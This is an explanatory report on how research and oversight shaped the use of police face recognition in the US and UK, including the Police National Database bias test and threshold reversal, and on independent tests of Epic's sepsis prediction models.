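In 2019, San Francisco banned police and other city departments from using face recognition. The NIST study had not yet come out, and none of the best-known wrongful arrests had become public. The city's lawmakers were worried about surveillance as well as accuracy. Lower error rates would address only the concern about accuracy, and could make surveillance worse by making people easier to track.

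Some later bans did not last. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. In July 2021, Virginia began requiring local police to get specific permission from the state legislature, which amounted to a ban. A year later, it replaced that rule with a law that permits searches under certain conditions.

Virginia's 2022 law is one of the clearest examples of research affecting the rules. It requires an algorithm to have achieved at least 98% true positives in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation in performance across demographic groups. The first requirement is poorly suited to preventing wrongful arrests, because an algorithm could have a high true positive rate and still produce many false matches. The second is more relevant, but its value depends on which errors officials compare and how much variation they consider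 minimal.

The federal government has acted more forcefully against a private company, Rite Aid, which the Federal Trade Commission barred from using face recognition. But the commission regulates businesses, so it could not simply impose the same penalty on a city police department. Police oversight depends much more on local rules, prosecutors and courts.

### New York's oversight reports

In 2020, New York City passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses but does not ban face recognition. The NYPD's inspector general, who is part of the city's Department of Investigation, checks whether the police comply.

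OIG-NYPD, the inspector general's office, released its first review in November 2022, examining the department's published policies. It found that the department had largely complied with the law but needed to explain more clearly what it was doing, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. The following year, S.T.O.P. reported that the NYPD was still rejecting more than 93% of the inspector general's recommendations on the Act.

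The city then amended the law in 2025, and the NYPD revised its face recognition policy in February 2026 to comply. The policy's revision history cites the amendment. The sequence suggests that the legal requirement led to a change that recommendations had not, although the revised policy doesn't show that officers changed their behaviour.

Meanwhile, another wrongful arrest had raised doubts about the department's practice. In April 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams in a public lewdness case after a face search. He told CBS New York that he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. They eventually dropped it, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

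That August, his lawyers asked the inspector general to investigate. *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (Legal Aid Society, 2025) alleged that a second police unit looked for matches after the official face recognition unit had failed to find one, and that the fire department had run searches for police. If so, a more accurate algorithm or stricter rules in the official unit would not have prevented these searches.

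The inspector general published a new report on 17 November 2026, with the Legal Aid letter attached. As in 2022, the office found that the NYPD largely complied with the POST Act. It also found weaknesses in training, supervision and record keeping, The Chief reported.

Under NYPD policy, a second member of the team must review a face recognition match and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports second-hand in *Biometrics* (2026) that about a third of searches by the Intelligence Division went ahead without the supervisor's review. The company puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700, but that figure is doubtful because its two articles disagree about who ran the year's 26,000 searches. One attributes them all to the Intelligence Division, and the other to the Facial Identification Section. If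 the second is right, the number of unreviewed Intelligence Division searches could be much smaller.

CaraComp also reports that investigators used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, contrary to department policy. If a detective thinks a suspect resembles an actor and submits the actor's photograph, even an excellent algorithm will find people who look like the actor. NIST's accuracy figures don't apply to such searches, because the submitted photograph doesn't show the person the police want.

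The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and the NYPD said it was reviewing the report. The New York City Department of Investigation tracks such recommendations, and its *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) covers the status of 275 earlier ones to the NYPD, some more than a decade old. For face recognition, the most useful follow-up would count how many searches led to an arrest and how many of the people arrested were the wrong person.

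## The face search in Britain's Police National Database

Police forces across the United Kingdom share an intelligence system called the Police National Database, which includes a face search. In 2024 a government-commissioned test found that the search wrongly suggested women and Black and Asian people as matches far more often than white men. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the disparity, but reversed the change a month later because officers were getting fewer leads. The public did not hear about the test until December 2025, and the replacement software was still not in general use in November 2026.

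### How the search works

Officers use the search after a crime, when they have a picture of someone they can't name. The picture, called the probe image, usually comes from a security camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media post. Software from the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs that police have taken of people in custody. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the software and provides the search together with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports around 25,000 searches a month.

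The software returns the custody photographs that score above the threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer. A match officially counts as intelligence rather than evidence, and the officer must look for other evidence before acting on it.

The gallery includes people the police never charged. In 2012 the High Court ruled it unlawful to treat the custody images of unconvicted people the same way as those of convicted people, but Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that the police kept millions of them anyway. Any search could falsely match one of these people, so deleting their photographs would prevent some errors without changing the software.

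The Home Office added the face search in 2013 and upgraded the algorithm in 2021. Its own tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. The department therefore had some evidence of unequal errors about two years before the test that led to the threshold change. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey, reported the 2022 results. Liberty Investigates, the journalism arm of a human rights group, published the investigation with the Guardian.

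### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned that test in winter 2023, alongside work to increase face searching significantly. It chose the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which had tested software from another company, NEC, for two police forces earlier that year. The laboratory used a similar method and dataset for Cognitec's software and designed the test to reveal differences by race, age and gender.

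When the person in the probe image was also in the gallery, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of the test searches at the setting police used. The test also measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate. The table gives the laboratory's false positive rates at one of the settings it tested, and how many of 10,000 such searches would return a candidate at those rates.

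| Person in the probe image | False positive identification rate | Searches with a false match, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

At this setting, a search for an Asian person was 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people understates the problem for women. Wilding and Boffey also report that, at certain settings, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women.

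The Home Office's summary gave the 99% figure but none of these rates. It said only that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Readers had to open the laboratory's full report to see how large the differences were. Even then they could not tell which rates applied to real searches, because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police were using.

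### One month at a higher threshold

The Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and police chiefs learned of them in September. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold for possible matches. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender. It changed how police used Cognitec's software, which itself stayed the same.

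Forces soon complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now gave "results of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed its decision the month after making it. Ministers knew about the bias by October 2024.

POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, puts the number of searches in 2024 at 252,798, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches that returned a possible match from about 12,000 a month to about 3,000.

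These figures count every search that returned a possible match, right or wrong, so they don't show how many real suspects the police would have missed. The laboratory's results lend some support to the police complaint. Even for Black women, false matches appeared in only about 10% of searches, so they could hardly explain a fall of 42 percentage points on their own. The higher threshold probably hid many correct matches too. But the police may have been using a looser setting than the one in the table, and pictures from shop cameras may be much worse than the laboratory's images.

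Results from individual forces suggest that a possible match often doesn't identify a suspect. Cheshire police identified 126 suspects from 873 cases of theft and similar crimes between June and August 2024, just before the threshold went up, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime*. That is about 14% of cases, while about 56% of searches nationally were returning a possible match. In Scotland, almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. These comparisons are rough, because cases and searches aren't the same thing and an operator may reject a correct match if the picture is poor.

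The NPCC could have settled the question by checking the searches that lost their possible matches and counting how many had returned the right person. It could also have tried a threshold between the two. A proper comparison would have given ministers an estimate of how many extra offenders the police caught for each extra innocent person they investigated.

### Whether human checks make up for the errors

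The police argue that the search saves a lot of time. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) contrasts identification in minutes with about 14 days by other methods. Missing a match can also harm people, since the offender may go free and commit another crime. On this view, it's better for the software to suggest too many people than too few, because an operator and an investigator can reject the wrong ones.

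The Home Office relied heavily on those checks when it published the test, and said they had always been in place. The NPCC documents seemed to support its confidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches.

Critics doubt that the checks are strong enough. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, questioned whether the technology is useful only "if users accept racial and gender biases". Even if the checks prevent every wrongful arrest, police may question people they would otherwise have left alone, and nobody knows how often that has happened. Although the extra leads could help victims of any background, they come with more false matches, mostly of Black and Asian people.

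In APCC (2025), several leads of the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the police, called the safeguards inadequate and said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". A lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none occurred, because a force that doesn't record its searches may never connect a mistaken arrest with one of them.

In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary about allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors. One of them, an Asian man accused of a burglary 100 miles away, was arrested after the laboratory's report had become public. In its letter, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the committee asked how many such arrests there had been and how the Home Office was tracking them.

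### What changed after publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

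The delay mattered because the police kept running more than 20,000 searches a month, or roughly 300,000 between the reversal and publication. During that period, the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" such searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. Forces and local overseers could not consider the unpublished test when deciding how to respond.

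By the day of publication, the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia and had it tested, so publicity can't have caused the purchase. The private findings may have, since the department had commissioned the test of Cognitec's software partly to inform future investment. But Idemia's software is for a new national face-matching service, and the department chose it through an open competition in which the accuracy of the bidders' algorithms counted. The Home Office might have replaced Cognitec's software even if the test had found no bias.

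The police also reissued their training and guidance, and the NPCC updated its assessments of how the search affects different groups. These steps reminded officers of existing safeguards but did not lower the rate at which the software suggested the wrong people.

Publication brought more outside scrutiny. The Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine how forces use the search, and parliamentarians began asking which algorithm and settings the police were using. But the only step known so far to have reduced the disparity in actual police searches was the higher threshold of 2024. The police chiefs introduced and abandoned it without having to defend either decision in public.

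### The Idemia replacement

The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm with a method and dataset similar to those it had used for Cognitec's, so the result is much more useful than a vendor's own figures. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the new algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance".

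The algorithm may still be biased at other settings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noticed this qualification in a letter from the policing minister, Sarah Jones, and asked whether police would have to use the settings without significant bias. The Home Office had written that it would base the recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence, but that the police could consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". That would let police chiefs loosen the new system's threshold, as they did with the old one.

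Whether a test finds "no significant variation" also depends on its size. A small test can miss a real difference because the results for each group are too uncertain, and a very large one can detect a difference too small to matter. A police force would learn more from each group's error rate, with its margin of uncertainty, than from a finding of no significant variation.

The replacement has taken longer than the Home Office first suggested. In December 2025 the department expected it to be operational in 2026. The minister later told the committee that forces would pilot it, and in March the committee asked whether everyone outside the pilot was still using the old algorithm. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office said forces would be able to roll out the new algorithm from 2027. So most forces were presumably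 still using Cognitec's software more than two and a half years after the first findings.

The November announcement also called the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That is a stronger claim than the Home Office made about the laboratory's test in 2025, and it leaves out the condition about settings. Testing it will require measuring false match rates at whatever threshold the police adopt, on the kind of pictures they submit.

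### The 2026 inspection and audits

In November 2026 the inspectorate reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which searches with an existing picture instead of scanning a live crowd. Its findings undermine the argument that human checks make the software's errors harmless. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to quotations in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others did not always look for enough supporting evidence before acting on a match.

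The inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match, so most investigators may be following the rules. Still, the Home Office had told the public that investigators "always" looked for supporting evidence, and the police had reissued their guidance the year before. Some of the cases may predate that reminder, but it evidently did not reach everyone.

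Inspectors also found that officers were submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that forces were keeping custody images they should have deleted. A better algorithm would not solve either problem. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the NPCC, said police remained committed to using the searches responsibly and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

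Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the inspectorate. That is far above the 14% recorded under the stricter threshold, so the police had almost certainly not gone back to it after publication. It is also above the earlier 56%, perhaps because the police loosened the threshold further, submitted better pictures, searched other databases or counted matches differently.

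Poor record keeping makes such questions hard to answer. CaraComp reports that police did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Bot Mutiny reports that Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch raised the same concern and told the Guardian that treating matches as evidence "significantly increases the risk" of arresting innocent people.

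The ICO's audits found similar weaknesses. The ICO audited retrospective searching by Leicestershire's force, among others, and published findings on five forces in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that compliance was "inconsistent overall". Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that forces did better with live face recognition than with retrospective searches. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better records, and checks that the systems are accurate and that forces reduce the risk of bias.

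### The pause in Essex

Essex Police, by contrast, stopped using live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In live face recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. This is a different product from the software in the national database. Essex had commissioned academics at the University of Cambridge to study the live system, according to Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera*.

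Essex Police paused its use of the cameras before the ICO audited the force, so the audit can't have prompted the pause. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026), the ICO said it was still working with Essex to make sure the force dealt with the risks. It isn't clear whether the force has since started using the cameras again. If it has, only a new test would show whether it had fixed the problem.

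Essex could pause live face recognition alone because it ran its own cameras. A force worried about the national database could stop searching it or check matches more carefully, but replacing the algorithm was up to the Home Office. Live face recognition also matters less to routine detective work than searching custody photographs, so Essex probably lost fewer leads from the pause than forces nationally lost from the higher threshold.

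Supporters of live face recognition cite a trial in Croydon, south London. Police Professional reports one false alert among some 470,000 faces, and the Home Office counts 173 arrests. That is a good record, but it is little evidence of how well the national database works, because a watchlist is far smaller than a gallery of 19 million images. It also does not show that every live system works as well. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after live cameras misidentified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

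### The promised law

No single British law governs police face recognition, and forces rely on a mix of general rules. Big Brother Watch argued in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread without specific legislation and that rules were urgently needed. The inspectorate also said the law had not kept up, which made it harder for forces to know what safeguards they needed.

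On 4 November 2026 the government promised a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a framework that would give police specific powers and obligations, and a new independent body to monitor them. This body would replace several existing oversight roles and, in extreme cases, could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology.

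The published finding was probably not the main cause. The government opened its consultation on the law the same day it released the laboratory's report, so it had planned the consultation before the public could react. But ministers had known about the bias for more than a year, and the reaction to the report may have strengthened the case for a watchdog with enforcement powers.

Some of the proposals would do little about the national database. One would limit face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present, which makes sense only for live cameras. Another would require independent tests for bias, but the Home Office had already commissioned one of the database's search, and the police chiefs understood the results well enough to raise the threshold. A duty to publish the results promptly, or a watchdog with power over the settings, would have made it much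 harder to reverse that decision.

When the bias became public, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called for timely publication of this kind of research. On 17 November, in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the government's plans but asked how national technical standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Webster expected the Police Reform Bill to contain the details, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament.

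## The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital and that most of its alerts were false. Epic disputed the study but released a rebuilt model the following year. In tests published in 2026, the new version was much better at telling which patients were at risk, although most of its alerts were still false. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

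### How the model works and how it spread

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and each hour's delay is linked to a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But common signs such as fever and a high heart rate can also point to other conditions, so doctors may not recognise sepsis at first.

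Epic built its first model from records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a risk score. Its 50 or so inputs include test results, vital signs, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders. The model recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

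Epic released the model in 2018 as part of its records software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using by 2021. The model could use a hospital's existing records and show alerts in a program its staff already had open. Hospitals often adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients, so hundreds of hospitals relied on Epic's figures for how well the model worked.

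### The 2021 Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in June 2021. An external validation tests a model on data from places that were not involved in building it. The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

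The model's AUC was 0.63. Its fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so Tech Brew (2021) was mistaken in taking the new figure to mean that the model was correct 63% of the time. Its alerts were right much less often than that. The next table shows the results at a threshold of 6.

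| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all cases. It was only about twice as likely to flag a patient with sepsis as one without (33% against 17%).

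Even correct alerts often didn't help, because doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to 660 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged. An alert might have led to earlier treatment for the other 183. To find them, staff would have had to check 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each one who might have benefited.

### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said hospitals had to tune the model before using it.

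The threshold was within Epic's suggested range, and the hospital's operations committee had chosen it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Tuning the threshold would not have improved the AUC, and a hospital could not retrain the first version on its own patients because the model's weights were fixed.

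Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". This is a fair point, since faster treatment for even a few of them could have saved lives. But it leaves out the thousands of false alerts, which take up staff time and make staff more likely to ignore later ones.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. The Michigan researchers combined federal surveillance criteria with a definition based on diagnosis codes and signs of organ failure, while Epic had used billing codes. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes show that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, which an early warning has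 to predict.

The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured performance. When Dutta and colleagues later applied three common definitions to the same patients and the same scores from Epic's revised model, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 and the number of sepsis cases from 2,366 to 5,832. They also mention a study by Cull and colleagues at another health system, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model. So Epic's published range may have been accurate for its own definition, but it was a poor guide for a hospital that wanted to know whether alerts would come early enough.

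### Studies that found a benefit

Two months after the Michigan study, Epic could cite a randomised trial with a better result. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran the trial in its main emergency department between August and December 2019. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that 313 patients received standard care. For another 285, the original model's warning appeared in the patient's record and an emergency department pharmacist also received a notification.

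Patients in the second group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the first. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the first group. The two groups received similar amounts of fluids and antibiotics overall, so the warnings did not seem to cause overtreatment.

Because the trial was randomised, it is much stronger evidence of benefit than a comparison of patients before and after a hospital switches on an alert. But it tested the warning and the pharmacist together, and a pharmacist who prepares antibiotics as soon as a message arrives could save time even if the model is mediocre. The trial also took place in one emergency department and ended early, and stopping early can make a benefit look larger than it is.

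Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that other studies had tested the score in isolation, not as hospitals would use it. He is right that accuracy is different from benefit, which also depends on how well staff respond to the score. The model may also have been more accurate at MetroHealth than at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues cite a later emergency department study by Tarabichi and a colleague, in which the original model's AUC was 0.77.

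Other evidence was mixed. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after their health system introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues caution that a campaign against sepsis leads doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner with the model.

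Epic also said its model beat SIRS, a simple checklist that uses signs such as temperature and heart rate. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said the model found about 10% more patients with sepsis while alerting for 27% fewer patients (Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). TechTarget reported that a study of five hospitals found the model was more accurate than the simpler tools at high thresholds, but missed more cases and gave its warnings later.

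### Whether the model was following the doctors

The most serious objection was that the model relied on doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, and the original model counted an antibiotic order in the patient's record as a sign of sepsis. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor had already spotted the problem. If the patient met the formal definition of sepsis a few hours later, a researcher would count the resulting alert as an early warning, even though the doctor had learned nothing new from it.

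Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers evaluated the model three times, each time using less of the patient's record.

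| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The strong result in the first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The second row is close to the 2021 result. In the third, which is closest to what a doctor would want from an early warning, the model did slightly worse than guessing.

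University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggested that the model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions". That is probably part of the explanation, but predictions also get harder the earlier they come, because the record contains fewer test results. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only information such as vital signs, age and past visits. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's drop may have come from earlier predictions being harder.

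An alert that arrives after a doctor orders a test could still be useful if it helps the patient get antibiotics sooner. But when Kamran and colleagues included every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, even those after a test order, the AUC was still only 0.55.

### Why results varied between hospitals

Sepsis might have been unusually hard to predict at Michigan. A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The original model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other serious illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

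A model can easily tell a patient with sepsis from someone with a sprained ankle. The task is harder on a cancer ward, where many patients have a fast heart rate and abnormal blood tests whether or not they have sepsis. A large referral hospital treats many such patients, so it will tend to get worse results from the same software than a community hospital does.

Other independent tests support Michigan's result. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, pooled the independent tests of Epic's models that had been published by August 2025. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, and Epic's own figures were consistently higher, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to a more recent test of its revised sepsis model.

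### The revised model of 2022

Epic released the second version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) described three changes, based on company documents STAT had obtained. Epic began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

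The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ damage around the time doctors suspect an infection. Epic also replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can pick up combinations that fixed weights miss, such as a heart rate that matters only in a patient with low blood pressure.

Doctors' decisions still affect the model in two ways. Its inputs include the medicines a patient has received, and researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records usually treat orders for cultures and antibiotics as a sign that doctors suspected an infection. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would not count as a case in training or testing, so the tests can't measure how well the model finds such patients.

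The criticism probably influenced the new version. Its three main changes closely match the published complaints about antibiotic orders, the definition of sepsis and poor results at new hospitals. However, Epic had publicly defended the old model and has not publicly explained why it made each change. It also had commercial reasons to improve a product with several competitors. Pressure came from STAT's September 2021 report on the antibiotic problem as well as from the Michigan study. The 2024 study can't have prompted the revision, because it came out more than a year later and tested the old version.

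### Independent tests of the revised model

The best re-test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), ran both versions on the same patients. It covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The team included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had worked on the 2021 study, and Tarabichi. Each health system had trained the new model on its own data and was using it for alerts, while the old one ran unseen in the background.

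The new model did better at all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set each model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time independent researchers broadly confirmed its figures.

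The comparison may favour the new model somewhat. The researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used to train the new one. Staff also saw alerts only from the new model. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

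Two other teams tested the new model without showing its scores to staff, which avoids that problem. Dutta and colleagues studied a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the standard version, without local training, at three hospitals in the same region. All the figures in the table use the Sepsis-3 definition.

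| Test | Encounters | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These AUCs aren't directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021. The Michigan study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the newer ones include many people who went home from the emergency department and were easy to recognise as low-risk. At Mass General Brigham, such visits made up 68% of the total. The AUC there was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The new model is clearly better, but by less than the difference between 0.63 and 0.89 suggests.

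At Michigan, the old model caught 33% of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019, and about 12% of its alerts were right. In the winter of 2024–25, the new model caught 60% of cases, but the share of alerts that were right barely changed, at 13%.

The 60% figure is generous because Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. They did so because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, the new model caught about 42%. Many of them may have been so ill on arrival that no software could have given a useful warning, but hospitals should know that the model can't help with them.

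### Whether it still follows the doctors

Wong and colleagues repeated the test on which the old model had done worst. When they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In hospital stays where the new model gave a correct warning, the warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the problem.

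Dutta and colleagues also concluded that the model did not get significantly worse when they removed scores from after doctors had recognised sepsis. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Lactate tests were the most common first sign of a doctor's suspicion in the 2024 Michigan study. However, another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved at the same time. This suggests the mix of patients had also changed, so the drop may be weak evidence that the model depends on doctors' orders.

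### The false alarms that remain

The figures above may also understate the number of alerts. A patient who stays for five days gets about 480 scores, and most studies use only the highest. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began, which ignores any false alarms on earlier days. Patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, so they have less time to trigger a false alarm.

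They then checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. In a similar analysis, Wong and colleagues found higher AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

Local training may account for some of that difference in AUC. The method may explain more of it, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Sepsis usually appears soon after patients arrive, so giving new arrivals higher scores raises a model's AUC in most studies but not in theirs.

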